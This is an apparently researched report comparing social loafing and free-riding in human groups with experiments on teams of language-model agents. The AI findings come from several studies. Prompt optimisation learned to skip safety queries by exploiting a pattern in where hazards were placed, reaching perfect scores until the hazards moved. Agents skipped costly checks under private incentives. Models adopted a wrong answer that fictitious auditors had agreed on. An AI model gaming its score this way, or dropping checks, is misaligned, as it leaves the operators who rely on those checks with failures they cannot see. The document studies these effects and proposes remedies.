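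Opus's behavior is harder to interpret than its small error suggests. It queried in 14.8% of decisions just below break-even but in 46.3% of all decisions where querying was a private loss. It must therefore have queried more often somewhere further below break-even, where the loss was larger. A self-interested agent would do the reverse. In some of its written explanations, Opus, like Fable, acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. That priority fits the overall rate but doesn't explain why Opus queried less often near break-even.

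In the full game, Sol kept querying through most of the range in which an individual would gain by stopping, and stopped mainly once querying no longer gave the pair a net gain. This looks more like teamwork than private calculation. With the scripted partner, Fable queried at a private loss almost every time, but with a real one it had nearly stopped by a price of 0.15, and the pair never succeeded at any price. This may be partly because a query is worth much less with an unreliable partner. Whatever the reason, one version of the game is not enough evidence to call Fable generous or Sol selfish.

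A query rate can fall for reasons other than incentives. As the price rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of Muse's play in the required format fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, and unreadable work decisions are scored as decisions not to query. Muse never earned the local reward at any price, so it is very unlikely to have been holding back to collect it. Other models queried but made little use of the result. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried at 77.8% of its opportunities, but only 9.2% of opportunities ended with an agent using a correct warning. Its team success was zero, so anyone who looked only at that measure might have mistaken it for a free rider.

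Larger groups widened the differences between models. With ten agents in a ring, each able to query only for the next, Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% to 14.7%, while Sol's was still 96.0%. Each agent's reward for team success was 0.50 whatever the group's size, so diluted rewards can't explain the drop. But success now depended on all ten agents, so querying was an agent's best choice only if it believed that each of its nine teammates would query with a probability of at least about 98.8%. Opus may have doubted that its teammates would query, though the experiment didn't measure its expectations.

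The game gives models their payoffs as explicit numbers, which agents in ordinary use rarely see. The query price is only a number in the prompt and takes nothing from the model. The results therefore show how models respond to incentives described to them, which is relevant to operators who write token budgets or individual bonuses into instructions. They don't measure how often agents skip checks that take effort when nobody mentions a price. Malenfant describes a differently designed experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu in which language models hired other models under various contracts, and longer deliberation brought their choices closer to the economic prediction. If this result holds generally, models that reason more may follow private incentives more closely when a prompt contains them.

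### How the queries disappeared

Malenfant then tried to improve the teams with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews scored records of its own attempts and rewrites its instructions. On Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

In this version of the game, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. No single round revealed this, but the scores from many rounds did. Three separate optimization runs all learned to skip the top option and take the next one. Agents didn't have to check which option was unsafe to score well, and following this rule was the best way to earn points. Two agents that query, warn and choose correctly score 0.55 each, whereas two that guess correctly and collect the local reward score 1.00.

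To test whether the new instructions depended on the pattern, Malenfant froze them and changed which options were unsafe. When the hazard was unrelated to the visible values, Muse's team success fell from 100% to 12.5%. When the hazard moved to the option with the lowest value, success fell to zero, because the top option was now always right and the rule always skipped it. Muse with its original instructions scored 89.1% and 100% in the same two conditions, so the tasks hadn't become too hard.

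All three of Opus's optimized prompts reached 100%, but one queried every time and the other two almost never did. Under the changed hazards, the querying prompt stayed at 100% while the other two fell just as Muse had, so the three prompts' averages of 41.7% and 33.3% don't describe any one of them.

The term "free-riding" does not seem to fit these agents, because while the pattern held, skipping the query withheld nothing useful and neither agent was relying on the other's work. But an operator who depended on the checks would have lost them just when the team's score became perfect, and would have found out only when the hazards changed.

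### Rewarding the query itself

Malenfant proposes CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), which keeps GEPA as the source of new instructions but changes what they are judged on. For each visible pair of lists, it creates four versions that differ in which of the top two options on each list is unsafe. The versions look identical to the agents before they query, so no fixed rule about visible values can be right in all four.

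The method then uses counterfactual replay, which returns a run to an earlier point, changes one thing and runs it again to the end. It plays each version once with the query and again with the alternatives to querying. The value of the query is the difference in final score,

$$\text{value} = R(\text{query}) - \max R(\text{local action}),$$

where $R$ already includes the price and the lost local reward. An agent earns credit only if it queries in all four versions and comes out ahead in every one. Training starts with the decision to query, then moves on to writing the warning and to using it, with correct scripted behaviour standing in for the steps that the agents haven't learned yet. In a final stage the agents do everything themselves.

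With CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded, wherever the hazards were. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried in 99.0% of cases under the original arrangement, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% because warnings were still faulty or went unused. Under standard GEPA, its teams had succeeded in 2.9%.

Restoring the query didn't make it useful. In the original arrangement, all of Opus's queries led to a better result than the best replay without a query. That share fell to 25% when the hazard was unrelated to the visible values. It fell to zero when the hazard was on the lowest-valued option, because a partner without a warning would correctly pick the top option anyway. Opus kept querying even when the warnings changed nothing. This could be wasteful or sensible insurance, depending on how likely the hazards were to move again, which the agents had no way of knowing.

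The final prompts could also pass without earning any credit. In some of the four versions, an agent without a warning guesses correctly by chance, and a query then lowers the score from 0.775 to 0.55. Credit requires a gain in every version, so it is zero even if every agent queries and warns perfectly. But the last stage of training stops at an average of 0.60, which perfect execution reaches without any credit. All three Opus runs ended this way. In that stage, at least, Opus's prompts passed because the agents carried out the steps, not because the queries raised the reward in every version.

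The method also depends on control over where hazards appear, which is easy in a scripted game. Malenfant could create the four versions because the program that generates the game places each hazard and can move it without changing the text the agents see beforehand. In a team that reviews software, the hazard is a bug, and moving it changes the code the agents read.

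## Social loafing in human groups and its supposed counterpart in AI teams

Partners who share their output have a financial reason to hold back. Psychologists have found that people also hold back in groups even with no money to divide, on tasks as simple as pulling a rope or shouting. This is called social loafing, and researchers have now reported something similar in teams of language models. But a group can fall short even when all its members try their hardest, so the human experiments are useful here mainly for how they separated reduced effort from other causes of poor group performance.

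### The missing force on the rope

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, gathered the first data in the 1880s and published them in 1913. A man pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force. Three men together pulled 160 kg, or 85% of three times the solo figure, and eight pulled 248 kg, or 49% of eight times the solo figure. Psychologists long knew the experiment only from a brief German summary, and some thought Ringelmann was a German psychologist. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, used the original article to correct the account. Ringelmann was mainly comparing ways of pushing and pulling a load, with groups as a side interest. He attributed the loss to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could play a part.

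The psychologist Ivan Steiner called such a gap process loss, the difference between what a group produces and what its members could produce if they fully combined their abilities. Rope pulling makes the gap easy to calculate, because the group's potential is the sum of the solo pulls. Steiner noticed that Ringelmann's losses grow in proportion to the number of pairs of men who have to keep in step. Two men form one pair and lose about 9 kg, three men form three pairs and lose 29 kg, and eight men form 28 pairs and lose 256 kg, so the loss is about 9 to 10 kg per pair. This fits Ringelmann's explanation, but men who pulled less hard in bigger groups could have produced the same totals.

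### Groups that weren't there

In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) first repeated the experiment with 102 male students in groups of six. Their wooden frame had angled footrests to stop people slipping and a crank to keep the rope taut. Pairs pulled at 91% of their combined solo strength, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. Performance declined little beyond three people, perhaps because the frame removed some of the mechanical problems that Ringelmann's men had faced.

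In a second study, 36 students pulled alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. Each student wore a blindfold, supposedly so that the researchers could study visual feedback, and stood at the front of the rope. The people behind were the researchers' assistants. One of them made the rope sway by an inch or two, and there were occasional sounds of exertion, but no assistant pulled. None of the students became suspicious. With one imaginary partner they pulled at 90% of their solo strength, with two at 85% and with five at 86%. Poor coordination can't explain the loss, because nobody else was pulling.

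Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, took this to mean that reduced effort explains virtually all of the loss in rope pulling. That is about right for groups of three, where merely believing that others were pulling accounted for 15 of the 18 percentage points that real groups lost. But in groups of six it accounted for 14 of 22, and Ingham and colleagues warned that their two studies differed slightly in procedure.

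Latané and colleagues also found a weakness in the design. Students took off their blindfolds and watched the others while resting, so they knew they would be watched when it was their turn to pull. A student pulling alone could expect five spectators, but there would be none when everyone pulled together. Perhaps the students pulled harder alone to show off, rather than loafing in groups.

Latané and colleagues had participants make noise rather than pull a rope, because the rope equipment was cumbersome and inefficient. In the first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or together. Making noise together also has coordination problems, since sound waves partly cancel, voices point in different directions and people do not peak at the same moment. In the second experiment, six new groups shouted while wearing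 blindfolds and headphones. The headphones played a loud recording of six people shouting, so participants could not tell who else was making noise. Before each trial, a recorded voice announced who should shout. On some trials, one participant heard that a partner or the whole group would join in, while everyone else heard that this participant would shout alone. The number of people in the room stayed the same, so differences in audience size could not affect the results.

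The table shows output per person as a percentage of what people produced alone.

| | Two people | Three | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann, rope, real groups | 93 | 85 | | | 49 |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope, real groups | 91 | 82 | | 78 | |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope, believed groups | 90 | 85 | | 86 | |
| Latané and colleagues, clapping and cheering, real groups | 71 | | 51 | 40 | |
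| Latané and colleagues, shouting, real groups | 66 | | | 36 | |
| Latané and colleagues, shouting, believed groups | 82 | | | 74 | |

Latané and colleagues concluded that loafing and poor coordination each caused about half of the loss in shouting. By subtraction, loafing caused 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs, but only 26 of the 64 lost in sixes, or about two-fifths. Even two-fifths may overstate loafing's share, because the two losses probably multiply. If six people each shout at 74% of their solo level and the combined sound then loses about half its strength, the result is 0.74 × 0.49, or 36%. Loafing occurred in these experiments, but it wasn't the main reason large groups were so quiet.

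All the participants in these experiments were male students, working with people they had no particular reason to care about. Each worked sometimes alone and sometimes in a group. Latané and colleagues point out that a sensible participant might save his strength for the solo trials, where a good score would be credited to him. Someone who only worked in a group might loaf less.

### Why people ease off

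Latané and colleagues considered three explanations. First, people may think their partners are lazy or incompetent and see no reason to work hard for them. Second, they may aim to make enough noise rather than as much as possible. Latané and colleagues thought this unlikely because, before the first trial, the experimenters asked each group how loud to be and it replied in unison, "As loud as we can!" Third, people may hold back because nobody can tell how much each of them contributed. If a group divides its approval equally, each of *n* members gets only 1/*n* of the approval their own effort earns, which is the same weak incentive as an equal share of the money in a partnership.

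The last explanation is that people loaf when their individual effort can't be identified, which Williams, Harkins and Latané tested in 1981 with another pair of shouting experiments. When participants believed that the equipment could pick out their own voices even in a group, the loafing disappeared. When they believed that nobody could identify their scores, they eased off even when they shouted alone. So being in a group isn't what lowers effort, at least in this task. Feedback has a similar effect on tired people. In experiments that kept students working for 20 hours without sleep, performance deteriorated more in groups than alone, but it deteriorated less when everyone could see each member's results.

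People can loaf even when their individual work is visible if they think it makes no difference. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an educational page about the research, lists a feeling of redundancy as a cause alongside low identifiability. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun (1983) studied this feeling, which they called dispensability, by changing how the group's score depended on its members. People who thought they were weak eased off when only the best member's performance counted, and people who thought they were strong eased off when only the worst member's performance counted. Anonymity can't explain this reversal, because it would affect weak and strong members alike under both rules.

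In the hypothetical team of four language models, the two checkers work under the first kind of rule, since only one of them needs to catch a mistake. If the first checker catches nine mistakes in ten, the second can affect the outcome for only the remaining one. A person in the second checker's place would have little reason to read carefully, even with a supervisor watching. Giving the checkers different things to check would change that, but requiring them to sign their verdicts wouldn't.

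Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined these ideas in a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies. According to their collective effort model, motivation is the product of three factors: how much a person expects effort to improve performance, how much they expect better performance to lead to some outcome, and how much they value that outcome. Group members expect their effort to improve the group's performance less when their contribution is dispensable, and they expect less personal credit for their performance when their contribution is hard to identify. Because the factors multiply, a person who doesn't value the outcome won't work for it, however visible the work is.

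Their analysis found loafing across many kinds of task, but less of it among women and people from East Asian cultures. People loafed more when they expected their co-workers to do well, less when they worked with acquaintances, and not at all in groups they valued highly. In a 1989 study, Christopher Earley gave office paperwork to groups in the United States and China and found a similar cultural difference. People with an individualistic outlook did worst when they shared responsibility and nobody could trace their work. People with a collectivist outlook did somewhat better with shared responsibility than alone, whether or not anyone could trace their work.

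### Idle partners and extra effort

People who notice that a partner is idle may also do less themselves. In an experiment Kerr published in 1983, participants reduced their effort when a capable partner kept failing at the task, even though this hurt their own chances. They were much less likely to do this when the partner lacked the ability. They seem to have objected to being exploited, and to have preferred letting the pair fail to doing the work of someone who could have helped. Experiments with contribution games have found the same reluctance.

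Williams and Karau showed in 1991 that people who expect a partner to do badly sometimes work harder than they would alone, provided the result matters to them. This effect, called social compensation, can make a loafer harder to detect from the team's output, because a conscientious teammate may be making up the difference. Weak members may also work harder when the group can score no better than its weakest member, which psychologists call the Köhler effect. In Kerr and Bruun's experiments, the same scoring rule made strong members ease off.

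More recent work has questioned whether people normally loaf in groups. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, that psychologists came to see lost effort as nearly inevitable partly because they studied it mostly in laboratories. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swims from individual and relay races and found evidence that people can try harder in a team. Unlike someone shouting anonymously in a group, a relay swimmer competes in front of a crowd, has their leg timed, and belongs to a team that can't win unless every member swims well. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, combined the research on gains and losses in a preregistered meta-analysis, and built a single model of effort in teams from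 Shepperd's framework and the collective effort model.

Latané and colleagues noted that outcomes outside the laboratory vary widely. Private plots covered less than 1% of Soviet farmland but produced 21% of the country's farm output by value, which the researchers took as a sign of loafing on the collective farms. Yet Israeli kibbutzim, also collective farms, got more milk per cow than the rest of the country. Neither comparison isolates effort, since the farms differed in many other ways, but together they are evidence against a simple rule that people work less hard in larger groups.

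### Thirty agents and about one answer

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) examines how much independent information a team of language models provides as it grows. Thirty agents that always make the same mistakes are no better than one, even if none of them is loafing.

Suppose each of $N$ agents answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' successes is $\rho$. At $\rho=0$ the agents succeed or fail independently, and at $\rho=1$ they always do so together. The share of agents that answer correctly then has variance

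$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

A team of $N_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent agents would have variance $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.8, this is $30/(1+29\times 0.8)=30/24.2$, or about 1.24. Ten agents would reach 1.22, and no number of agents could exceed $1/0.8=1.25$. If the correlation falls as the team grows, extra agents can continue to contribute, so Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a curve that allows for either a constant or a falling correlation.

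For their main results, they measured the effective team size by the variety of the answers. This version is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the team's answers in bits. It equals 1 if all the agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and $N$ if every answer is different.

The most detailed experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered alone in the first round, then saw its teammates' answers in the next two rounds and could revise its own. In the self-correction control, each copy could still revise its answer but saw only its own earlier answer, not its teammates' answers. In the noise control, it saw answers that other copies had given to different questions, which added irrelevant text of about the same length.

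The table gives results for 30 copies on two multiple-choice question sets, MMLU-Hard and GPQA, and one set of numerical word problems, GSM-Hard. The last two columns show the percentage of questions on which the team's most common answer was right.

| | Effective size: debate | Effective size: self-correction | Effective size: noise | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
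| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 26.4 | 28.2 |

On MMLU-Hard, agreement among the agents was about 0.97 before any communication and 0.94 after the debate, on a scale where 1 means they always give the same answer. The agents were copies of one model choosing among only four options, so this redundancy isn't a reaction to being in a group. On the word problems, agreement started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 in debate, compared with 0.42 after self-correction, so seeing their teammates' answers clearly did make the agents converge.

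Convergence didn't make the teams much less accurate, however. With self-correction as the measure of what the team could do, the process loss from debate was 0.8 points on MMLU-Hard, 1.9 on GSM-Hard and −0.5 on GPQA, and none of these differs reliably from zero. The agents weren't passive either. In teams of ten on the word problems, 8.8% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right during the debate and only 0.5% from right to wrong. The GPQA result is more worrying, because all 30 agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 48% of questions, which a majority vote can't correct.

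None of these measures shows how hard an agent tried. Thirty agents that solved every problem correctly would all agree, so their effective team size would be 1. The prompts asked for the answer first and no more than four lines of reasoning afterwards, so response length would also be a weak measure of effort. In this report's terms, most of the thirty are redundant agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna named the effect after Ringelmann because output falls short of potential as the group grows, but they call the resemblance "a structural analogy" and don't claim that the agents loaf. They fit the same curve to human and machine data, and estimate correlations of 0.02 to 0.35 for human groups and 0.56 to 0.85 for debating models. The human figures come from quantities such as force and loudness, and the machine figures from the variety of answers, so the comparison can't show that models are worse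 teammates. A declining curve also doesn't require human psychology. Ingham and colleagues mention a study of ants in which pairs dragged their prey with about 94% of their combined solo force, and groups of three or four with 77%.

The distinction affects what an operator should do. A loafing person may work harder once others can tell who did the work, but putting names on the answers of thirty identical models would leave the answers just as similar. Bertalanič and Fortuna had more success mixing three model families, which raised the effective size of a 30-agent team from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.79 to 2.25 on the word problems, though both remain far below thirty.

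### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li make a stronger claim in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, reporting "cognitive loafing" by leading models. Each model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through computer logs. The prompt began with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. In some conditions it also named one or more AI auditors who would supposedly evaluate the model's answer and correct its errors. When there were two, three or five auditors, the prompt stated that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong code, but it gave no opinion for a single auditor. None of the auditors existed, so this is a believed-group experiment like those with blindfolds and headphones, except that imaginary groups of two or more were also given an opinion.

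The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model gave the right code. SWE-bench, GAIA and Multi-Challenge are existing benchmarks that supplied only the surrounding text, and the task was the same throughout.

| | No auditors | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench text | 100 | 97 | 23 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA text | 100 | 96 | 43 | 50 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge text | 98 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
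| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA text | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These drops are large, but Shehata and Li's "loafing rate" is the share of runs in which the model adopted the wrong code, so it measures conformity. A model could reach the wrong code by skipping the work, or by doing the work and then deferring to the auditors. Their theory includes a term for effort, but they didn't measure effort directly, for example by counting the steps or tokens a model spent on the problem.

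The results also fit conformity better than social loafing. In eight of the nine combinations of model and text, adding one auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Accuracy collapsed with two auditors, when the wrong consensus first appeared. If group size were responsible, accuracy should have fallen further with three and five auditors, but it mostly recovered a little. The order of the auditors also mattered. On the GAIA text, GPT-5.4 was right in 37% of runs when the prompt named a Claude auditor before a GPT auditor, and in 61% when the order was reversed. The group had the same members both times, so social loafing does not easily explain the difference.

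A conscientious agent could also have good reason to defer. Suppose it has worked carefully and is 95% sure of its answer. Two reviewers, each right 90% of the time, independently agree on a different answer. The chance that the agent is wrong and both reviewers are right is $0.05\times0.9\times0.9=0.0405$. The chance that the agent is right and both reviewers are wrong is at most $0.95\times0.1\times0.1=0.0095$. The odds are more than four to one against the agent's answer. In this experiment the agent could have settled the question by checking the logs, so deferring was a mistake, but not necessarily an attempt to avoid work.

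Some of the models' written reasoning supports this reading. A second model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how many of the linking facts it cited. With the SWE-bench text and two auditors, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.40 but gave the right code in only 23% of runs. It must often have cited much of the evidence and then given the wrong answer. Its average without auditors was 4.94, however, so some loss of effort is possible. With the GAIA text and no auditors, it averaged only 1.07 but was right every time, so it was evidently doing work that it didn't write down. As Shehata and Li acknowledge, sparse written reasoning therefore doesn't show a lack of effort.

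The best candidate for loafing is the one exception, GPT-5.4 with the Multi-Challenge text. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor with no stated opinion, and it adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs. It usually didn't engage with the suggested code at all. Perhaps it left the problem to the auditor, who was supposed to correct errors. But Multi-Challenge consists of conversations with users, and the model may have responded to the conversation instead of the task inserted into it. Claude found the code in only about half of its runs with this text, whether or not there were auditors, which suggests the task was easy to miss.

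Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, avoided one of these ambiguities by keeping the group the same size. One agent always read the opinions of five others before deciding, and the number told to argue for a wrong answer varied from none to five. Most models' accuracy held up against one or two such opponents but collapsed against three, a majority. With all five arguing for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also reduced accuracy more. Ko and colleagues call this social conformity, and it can occur without the deciding agent working less.

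The results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to effort. With five well-meaning peers, the deciding agent generally did as well as it did alone, or slightly better. It could have reached the same score by considering the question afresh and comparing the arguments, or by copying the most common answer without thinking.

### How to test an agent for loafing

In the rope-pulling experiments, output was almost a direct measure of effort. Output is a less reliable measure of effort in language models, so a test has to record the two separately. It should give the same agent the same task both alone and when the agent is told, falsely, that it is part of a team. It should not show the agent any teammates' answers that it could copy.

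Suppose an agent has to check forty invoices for altered figures, without knowing how many figures were altered. Each invoice is in a separate file, so the number of files the agent opens and the number of sums it recalculates roughly measure its effort. Its accuracy is the share of altered figures it finds. An agent that opens only thirty files might still find every altered figure by luck, and its accuracy would then not show that it skipped ten invoices.

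In the solo condition, the instructions state that the agent is the only one checking the invoices. In the team condition, they state that three other agents are also each checking all forty invoices, because the agent might otherwise assume that the team has divided the work. A further control mentions three agents busy with something unrelated, in case the mere mention of others changes how the model behaves. The instructions about who will read the results should be identical in every condition, to avoid the problem with Ingham's spectators.

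Models have some advantages over students as participants. Each run can use a fresh copy, which doesn't get tired and can't save its strength for the solo trials. Large samples are also affordable. If the number of files opened typically varies by 40% of its average from run to run, about 250 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop in that average.

A reliable drop in effort in the team condition would be social loafing, whether or not accuracy also fell. The experimenter could then test whether it has the same causes as in people. To vary identifiability, the experimenter could tell the agents either that each will be scored separately or that only the merged list will be scored. To vary dispensability, the agents could be told that an altered figure counts as found if any of them reports it, or only if all of them do. If individual scores or the stricter rule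 restored the effort, the resemblance to people would be much closer than anything the 2026 experiments have shown. That result still wouldn't reveal the mechanism, since a model trained on human writing might have learned to imitate how people behave in group projects.

A last condition would add a false report from the teammates that the invoices contain no errors. If the agent opens as many files as before and then agrees with the report, it has conformed without loafing.

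## Public goods experiments with people and with AI agents

Effort is hard to measure even in a task as simple as checking invoices. Economists avoid this problem in the laboratory by replacing effort with money. In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project that benefits everyone equally, so each contribution can be measured exactly. Most of these experiments show how people and language models respond to free riders they can see. A few add errors to what the players see, which puts the players in a position closer to that of someone auditing an AI team.

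### Four players with 20 tokens each

In the most common version, four players start with 20 tokens each. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player, and a token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$ tokens, that player ends up with

$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j.$$

Each contributed token brings the group 1.6 in total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who ends up 0.6 worse off. The table shows what happens if each player contributes either everything or nothing.

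| Players who contribute everything | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | | 20 | 80 |

A player earns 12 more by giving nothing, whatever the others do. If all four give nothing, each ends up with 20 instead of the 32 they could have had. As in Holmström's theorem, the person who bears the cost gets only a share of the gain. The table also shows that with one free rider, the three contributors still get 24 each, which is more than the 20 they would have if nobody gave anything. With two free riders, the contributors get only 16 each.

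A shared reward would remove this conflict, so the game is a better model of agents with their own budgets or bonuses than of a team trained on one score.

### Matching what others give

Most people in public goods experiments start by contributing generously and later stop. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which people gave 40% to 60% of their tokens at first, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. If people understood the game and cared only about their own earnings, nobody would contribute in any round.

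Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, offered an explanation for both the generosity and its decline. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how many tokens they would give for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. Each student also chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. A random draw then selected one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three contributed their single choices, so either answer could affect real money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

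Of the 44 participants, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did.

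That mixture is enough to make cooperation break down. Suppose three players each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or 6.7, and gives that. In the next two rounds they give 4.4 and 3.0. If they instead give a tenth less than the average they see, their contributions are 10, 6, 3.6 and 2.2. They don't need to know who the free rider is, because they can work out the others' average from the group's total. Each can respond only by giving less, which hurts each of the other two contributors as much as it hurts the free rider.

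Generosity alone doesn't explain why people match what others give. Theories of altruism, or of the "warm glow" of giving, predict that a person in this game gives the same amount whatever the others give, as *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out.

Some of the apparent cooperation may be confusion. Players who don't realize that keeping tokens always earns them more may contribute without any generous motive, and may copy others because they don't know what else to do. James Andreoni found in 1995 that, on average, about three quarters of participants cooperated, and about half of those were confused about the incentives. Fischbacher and colleagues had every student answer ten control questions correctly before playing, but in 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found that standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding.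 They had people play with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution, and found the same types of player, including conditional cooperators. People who misunderstood the game gave more. So the figure of 50% for conditional cooperators probably overstates how many people match others out of fairness. Confusion is a poorer explanation of what people do once they can punish one another.

### Punishment with an accurate record

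Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment version, each player saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce that person's earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and heavier punishment cost progressively more. The screen shuffled the others' contributions each round, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a grudge against a particular person. Punishment is itself a public good, and a selfish player would never punish, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group enjoys any improvement.

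In groups that stayed together, average contributions were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round, 53% of the students in these groups gave nothing when they couldn't punish, and 82.5% of the same students gave everything when they could. Even in groups that changed every round, the average rose from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens with punishment.

The students mostly punished those who contributed little. In the stable groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points. Members who were punished after holding something back gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Punishment at first lowered these groups' earnings, but from the fourth round they earned more with it than without. Fehr and Gächter's later paper, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), again found that people mainly punish free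 riders and that this leads to high contributions.

But people sometimes punish contributors as well as free-riders. Fehr and Gächter suggest several reasons, including players' mistakes and blind revenge by people punished in the previous round. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) and found that punishing contributors was common in Athens and Muscat but rare in Bonn. Where it was common, the option to punish did little to increase cooperation.

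### Punishment with errors in the record

All of these players knew exactly what the others had given. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) removed that certainty. In Bonn, 192 people, mostly students, played the four-player game for ten rounds. A player saw each other member's true contribution with a probability of 100%, 90% or 50%, depending on the condition, and otherwise saw a random wrong number between 0 and 20. A punishment point cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. Everyone also received 10 extra tokens per round to keep or spend on punishment.

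The last two columns of the table show how much of the possible gain the groups achieved. 0% is the result when nobody contributes or punishes, and 100% is the result when everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. The data for an accurate record without punishment come from the study by Herrmann and colleagues.

| | Average contribution | Decisions that led to punishment | Gain, rounds 1–5 | Gain, rounds 6–10 |
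|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, accurate record | 16.8 | 12.8% | 42% | 69% |
| Punishment, 90% accurate | 16.4 | 17.5% | 48% | 44% |
| Punishment, 50% accurate | 11.3 | 25.2% | 12% | 8% |
| No punishment, accurate record | 9.2 | | 55% | 37% |
| No punishment, 50% accurate | 8.8 | | 54% | 34% |

In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, people punished about twice as often with the least accurate record as with an accurate one, though a little more mildly each time. The team had expected people to punish less when they couldn't trust the record.

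Each punishment point destroyed 4 tokens, and each player decided in every round whether to punish each of three others. With the 50% record, players assigned an average of 0.46 points per decision, so punishment cost 3 × 0.46 × 4, or about 5.5 tokens per person per round. Players contributed 2.5 tokens more than in groups with the same poor record and no punishment, but the increase was worth only 1.5 tokens per person, so they would have been better off if they had all ignored the option to punish.

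The 90% record hardly reduced contributions, but groups that used it missed most of the later improvement. With 12 groups in each condition, the gap between 44% and 69% is suggestive but not conclusive.

Punishment also had opposite effects depending on how much members had given. For each punishment point received, those who had given less than the average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had given the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions didn't differ reliably with the accuracy of the record. A faulty record probably did harm by directing more of the punishment at people who were already contributing.

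In the two conditions without punishment, players who saw exactly what each member gave contributed hardly more than players whose information was wrong half the time. In the shouting experiments, people stopped loafing once they believed others could identify their voices. The players here saw amounts that weren't tied to lasting names, and free riders faced no consequences.

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested a 10% error rate in much longer games, with 339 students in Sydney playing in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which paid each group member 10. Everyone in a group saw the same record of contributions. In the noisy condition, one contribution in ten appeared as no contribution, but a failure to contribute was always shown correctly. Each token spent on regular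 punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on strong punishment took 6.

| | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
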